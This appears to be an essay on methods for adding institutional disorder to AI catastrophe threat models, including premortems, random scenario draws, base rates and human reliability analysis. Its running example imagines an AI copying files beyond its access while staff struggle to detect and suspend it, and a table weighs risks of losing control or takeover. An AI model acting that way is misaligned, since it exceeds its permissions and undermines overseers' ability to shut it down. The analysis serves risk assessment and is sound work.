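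Thomas assumes that the survivor already knows how likely each eruption was to be fatal. For nuclear crises, that probability is disputed. If people have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each crisis, they have an 81 per cent chance of surviving two. If the chance is 50 per cent for each, it falls to 25 per cent for both. Surviving two crises therefore favours the optimistic figure by about three to one, which is useful evidence but far from proof. It also doesn't show whether people survived because of rules, improvisation or luck.

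Surviving a crisis can be less reassuring if it nearly ended in disaster. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who writes about nuclear risk, compares the record of avoiding nuclear war to a long run of coin tosses that all came up tails. Heads, which stands for nuclear war, is probably rare if every coin fell flat at once, but it is more likely than the results alone suggest if some coins balanced on their edge first. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) warns that people are too confident that leaders can control such crises, and argues that researchers should take luck seriously.

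A simpler bias also works in the other direction, because a lone officer who defies the system makes a better story than a false alarm that three departments check and dismiss. The record of rescues may therefore overrepresent improvisation relative to routine competence. Disasters with many survivors, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, are a better guide because investigators can study both failed and successful improvisation.

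### Which threat models depend most on order

Leaving out disorder can make a threat model either too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on how many people have to act correctly and whether they are trying to cause the harm or prevent it.

Threat models that rely on detecting and shutting down a dangerous AI are among the most sensitive to institutional disorder. Somebody has to notice the problem, report it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The shutdown works 81 per cent of the time if each step succeeds with probability 0.95, but only 24 per cent of the time if that probability is 0.7. A refusal to follow a bad order could prevent a catastrophe, but on these figures such refusals would have to do so often to make up for the lower chance of a successful shutdown.

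At the other extreme, an AI could be so capable that it would almost always defeat even a perfectly organised government. If an orderly government would stop it only 2 per cent of the time, disorder can add at most two percentage points to the risk once the AI exists.

| Threat model | Sensitivity to disorder | Likely effect of disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Company must detect and shut down a dangerous AI | High | Raises risk |
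| Rival companies or countries must agree to pause | High | Raises risk, though it may also slow the race |
| Small group uses AI to make a weapon | Medium | Unclear, since it hampers attackers and defenders |
| Society loses control gradually through ordinary commerce | Low in any one crisis | Raises risk if regulation keeps failing for years |
| AI overwhelms even competent defenders | Low once the AI exists | May delay the AI |

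The effect of disorder also depends on which risk is being estimated. Every delay should count as a reduction in the risk of a catastrophe before 2030. But those delays are irrelevant to how likely a company is to keep control of a dangerous AI it has already built, and an orderly threat model will usually understate the risk that the company loses control.

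## Methods for putting disorder into threat models

Analysts can add disorder to a threat model by asking for "surprising" outcomes, extending a fault tree, or having people role-play a dispute. Five other methods are better for uncovering particular failures, estimating how often they happen, or testing whether a plan would still work despite them.

### Explaining a failure that has not happened

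*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the easiest method, the premortem. A leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons, then they take turns reading them out until the list is complete. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In a premortem at one large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired.

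Prospective hindsight means imagining that a future event has already happened. In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, J. Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who did this gave about 30 per cent more reasons for the event, as Collins points out in *The premortem*. The researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were. Klein therefore overstates the result when he writes that prospective hindsight made people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

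Later tests of the premortem mostly measured confidence. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar effect among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were overconfident, and neither experiment tested whether they were.

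Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* came closer to testing accuracy. According to Collins, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo, based on a historical case. In 45 minutes, the premortem teams were better than the brainstorming teams at finding serious risks that people had missed in the real case. The study also counted a risk as high-quality only if experts found it both creative and plausible. That measure was less useful for finding disorder, because a real but odd-sounding risk could have scored badly.

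Klein also asks for "plausible reasons", so a premortem can still filter out disorder that seems implausible. But he encourages people to mention problems they would normally keep quiet about "for fear of being impolitic". The method may therefore be better at getting people to mention disorder they would leave out from tact than disorder they find hard to believe.

Premortems may also lead people to blame the wrong things. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, in which people explained imagined failures of their own sports predictions, health goals or word puzzles. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but it led people to blame more of their failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Staff at an AI company might likewise blame a failed shutdown on foreign hackers rather than their own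 quarrels. One remedy would be to have outsiders do a second premortem.

Even a good list of possible failures may do little to change a team's plans. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams making computer games. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons why its project might fail, including poor communication within the team, and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons were about games being too complex, but few teams simplified their designs.

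In government, the main drawback of premortems is political. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, recommend them for national security. Miller learned the technique from Paul Van Riper, who commanded the Red force in Millennium Challenge. They warn that opponents inside government can use the list of possible failures to attack a plan, that the results may leak, and that participants may weaken the plan to avoid every risk. They therefore held premortems quietly, with people they trusted and no written record. That may make participants more honest, but it also keeps any disorder they identify out of published threat models.

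### Drawing stories at random

A writer can use random numbers to decide when disruptions occur, instead of always picking the most likely next event. She lists the steps of the story and gives each a probability of going wrong, with higher probabilities in turbulent periods so that disruptions cluster. She then draws random numbers to determine the type of period, which steps go wrong, and what kind of disruption occurs at each of those steps. She writes the resulting story, however odd it is, and repeats the procedure many times.

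This example uses random numbers to decide what goes wrong in a short version of the scenario in which an AI copies files it had no reason to access. It assumes that half of all periods are turbulent, and that a step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time in a turbulent period and 5 per cent in a calm one. The numbers run from 00 to 99 and come from the start of *A Million Random Digits*, which RAND published in 1955. The period is turbulent if the first number is below 50. The first number is 10, so the period is turbulent, and any step with a number below 30 goes wrong.

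| Step | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm reaches the security team | 09 | Goes wrong |
| The team finds out what the AI copied | 73 | As planned |
| The chief executive orders a suspension | 25 | Goes wrong |
| Engineers suspend the AI | 33 | As planned |
| Government officials arrive | 76 | As planned |
| The officials agree on a response | 52 | As planned |

The writer uses the next two numbers, 01 and 35, to pick the kinds of disruption. She has allowed four equally likely kinds: a quarrel (00–24), an absence (25–49), a lost message (50–74) and an action without permission (75–99). She therefore gets a quarrel and an absence. She might write that an analyst sits on the alarm for a day because he isn't speaking to the head of security, and that the chief executive is on a long flight when the team needs his order. She invents the details, but she doesn't have to decide whether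 a quarrel is realistic enough to include.

Continuing through RAND's digits produces two periods in which nothing goes wrong, then one in which the engineers fail to suspend the AI and the officials disagree. In the long run, nothing would go wrong in 43 per cent of the stories.

Nobody seems to have tested whether random stories improve forecasts about AI. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) offers some support for using more than one story, warning that planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to anchor on their first estimate of a risk. A computer can generate thousands of random outlines almost instantly, but writing them up takes time, so the writer may develop only some of them. She should choose those at random too, because choosing the ones she finds convincing would filter for plausibility again.

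The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a different procedure for its scenarios about advanced AI. It began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into roughly ten scenarios. The discarded combinations included those in which America and China race to build AI before it can speed up research, because the team thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without that speedup. But governments sometimes race without a good reason, and random sampling would keep some of those combinations. The team knew that people disagree about plausibility, so it asked outside experts to challenge its choices.

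### Counting past failures

The best source of probabilities for a random draw is the record of similar institutions. An analyst chooses a clearly defined type of failure and a group of comparable organisations, preferably before she knows the results. She then divides the number of failures by the number of organisation-years in the record.

For example, Strategy&, the consulting arm of PwC, tracked chief executives at the world's 2,500 largest public companies. In 2018, 17.5 per cent of the companies changed chief executive, and about a fifth of the changes were forced, a rate of about 3.5 per cent a year. Suppose that this rate applies to five AI companies over three years, and that each company's result in each year is independent of all the others. There are then 15 chances for a forced departure, and the probability of at least one is

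1 − 0.965¹⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a market crash or a scandal could threaten several chief executives at once. If all five always lost their jobs together, the probability would be only 10 per cent. Large public companies may also be a poor comparison. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its board can't easily remove him. If two of the five were impossible to remove, the probability would fall to 27 per cent, still assuming independence.

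The analyst could instead use the AI companies' own record. OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman was the only such case at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from 2023 to 2025, or one in about 15 company-years. That rate would give a 64 per cent probability of at least one more case among the five in the next three years, but it is based on a single event, and that event is partly why people are interested in the question.

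Two events can each be likely over three years and still be unlikely to happen in the same month. At 3.5 per cent a year, the chance that a particular company forces out its chief executive in a particular month is about 0.3 per cent. A writer who puts the dismissal in the same month as an AI's escape needs a reason why one makes the other more likely, such as an argument over how to respond to the escape.

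Broken promises are harder to count because outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept a promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to copy a model, was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

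A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could keep its promise and still score zero. Companies also have good reasons not to publish security details. It would therefore be wrong to put an 83 per cent chance of broken security promises into a threat model.

A promise to publish something is easier to check. Twenty companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so. That is a failure rate of 40 per cent, but it covers only one promise, so an analyst can't treat it as a yearly rate.

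The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined nine companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their AI approached certain danger limits. At least three of the other five had no published safety framework to weaken, so four out of nine understates how often companies retreated. The institute is not neutral, since it has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that some companies seemed to have weakened their commitments without explaining why. Anyone building a threat model who gives a company's promise to pause a 95 per cent chance of holding should explain why that promise is more reliable than the ones that were weakened or dropped.

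### Putting human error into a fault tree

Some mistakes are too rare or too specific for an analyst to find a base rate. Nuclear engineers estimate these with human reliability analysis, which breaks a job into tasks and gives each a probability of error. A simple version called SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies these figures to allow for bad conditions. For diagnosis, high stress and a badly run organisation each double the probability, and poor written procedures multiply it by five.

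Suppose that all three conditions apply to an engineer who has to interpret an alarm at an AI company. Together they multiply the probability of error by 20. SPAR-H corrects the result when there are several bad conditions, so that it can't exceed 1:

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 19 + 1) ≈ 0.17.

The analyst adds "engineer misreads the alarm" to the fault tree with a probability of 0.17, alongside equipment failures such as broken sensors. If a colleague checks the engineer's work independently and is just as likely to make a mistake, both will be wrong about 3 per cent of the time. But a colleague who has already heard the engineer's explanation may agree with it. The method's rule for high dependence puts the colleague's chance of error, if the engineer is wrong, halfway between 0.17 and 1, or about 0.58. Both are then wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

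The multipliers are the weak point. They describe trained crews in nuclear plants, and nobody has shown that they apply to AI companies. They are uncertain even for nuclear plants. When researchers compared more than a dozen teams' predictions with the performance of real crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway, the teams' estimates for the same task sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more.

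Human reliability analysis also works better for things people fail to do, such as opening a valve, than for harmful things they do. Analysts can list the actions a procedure requires, but not everything else somebody might do, and they can't assign a probability to an act they haven't thought of. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because they thought the reactor's cooling system was too full, when it was losing water.

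The commission later supported a method called ATHEANA, in which analysts ask what conditions would make a harmful act seem right to a competent operator, then estimate how likely those conditions are. Analysts can uncover mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island this way, but it takes a team of specialists much longer. They are also less likely to find an act done for no good reason, such as an engineer disabling an alarm to annoy a rival.

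### Writing the story in which a policy works

In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed that people who recommend a policy test it by writing a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether anyone could serve their own interests better by acting differently. They then change their assumptions by asking questions such as "What if the CEO secretly wants to be a dictator?" If they can't write a scenario in which the policy solves the hard problems, the policy probably needs more work.

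The method can reveal that a proposal is only a fine-sounding aim, relies on a bad analogy, or leaves out the most important problem. In its own scenario, the project's team wanted America and China to agree to pause AI development, but realised that neither country could reliably check the other's compliance because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The team then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. Writing the scenario improved the plan in this case, but all the evidence comes from the team's own examples. Nobody has compared policies that went through the process with similar ones that didn't.

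The post's self-interest test allows for people who act against their interests out of ignorance or because they fail to coordinate, but the writer has to give the reason. This requirement favours feuds with a motive over pointless accidents. One reader thought the test fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, and a reply that appears to come from AI Futures Project called it a "sanity check for plans". A plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally if its author can argue that he probably will.

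Another reader thought scenarios should state who may decide, who can overrule them, and who will obey without being forced. This would help because a writer who has to name the person with authority to suspend an AI may discover that two people each think they have it.

The post acknowledges that a scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, and that debates about it can get stuck on minor details. A scenario also follows one path without showing which parts are uncertain, because it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Writing one can make the author overconfident or lead her to design a policy for that one future. The project therefore recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points, and considers even a single page better than nothing.

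### Three objections

A threat model needs to include the effects of disorder more than its causes. A quarrel, an illness and a mistyped address can all delay a warning by two days. An analyst can group thousands of causes under a few effects, such as a warning that arrives late, an order that nobody carries out, or an action that nobody authorised. This grouping addresses an objection to all these methods, that any list will be arbitrary because there are unlimited kinds of disorder. The analyst should estimate the total probability of each effect before listing its causes, because people tend to raise the total when they see a longer list.

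Another risk is that readers will stop taking the scenario seriously. Eli Lifland's worry about giving critics ammunition is reasonable, but an author could attach a note to each strange event describing a similar real one, or publish the probabilities before drawing the story from them. Critics would then have to argue that quarrels are rarer than she assumed, which is more useful than arguing that a particular quarrel seems silly. It is unclear whether this would win over a sceptical official, and an author with one chance to make her case may reasonably choose a simpler story.

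Critics can also object, often correctly, that the numbers are invented, and drawing 10,000 simulated stories from a guess doesn't make the guess more accurate. But leaving disorder out gives it a probability of zero, which is also an invented number and usually a worse one. Analysts can at least show how much the guess matters. In the six-step example, raising the chance of trouble at each step of a turbulent period from 20 to 40 per cent raises the probability of at least one disruption from 50 to 61 per cent. If a decision would be the same at both ends of that range, analysts don't need a better estimate to make it.

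### Choosing a method

A premortem followed by one carefully written story is usually enough to explain how a catastrophe could happen. The story needs to include only the disorder that helps cause the harm, and the writer doesn't have to know how common that disorder is.

Estimating a probability requires base rates or, where none exist, human reliability analysis for specific tasks. Random sampling can then combine the figures and allow for disruptions that cluster. Premortems and scenario scrutiny are poor guides to probability, because a premortem starts by assuming failure and scenario scrutiny starts by looking for success.

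Scenario scrutiny is a sensible first test, since it can rule out a plan that wouldn't work even if everyone cooperated. The people who would carry out the plan can then hold a premortem, and analysts can run the revised version through a few hundred random stories. The analysts should report results for calm and turbulent periods separately. In the six-step example, a plan that can cope with one disruption but not two would work in 97 per cent of calm periods and only 42 per cent of turbulent ones.
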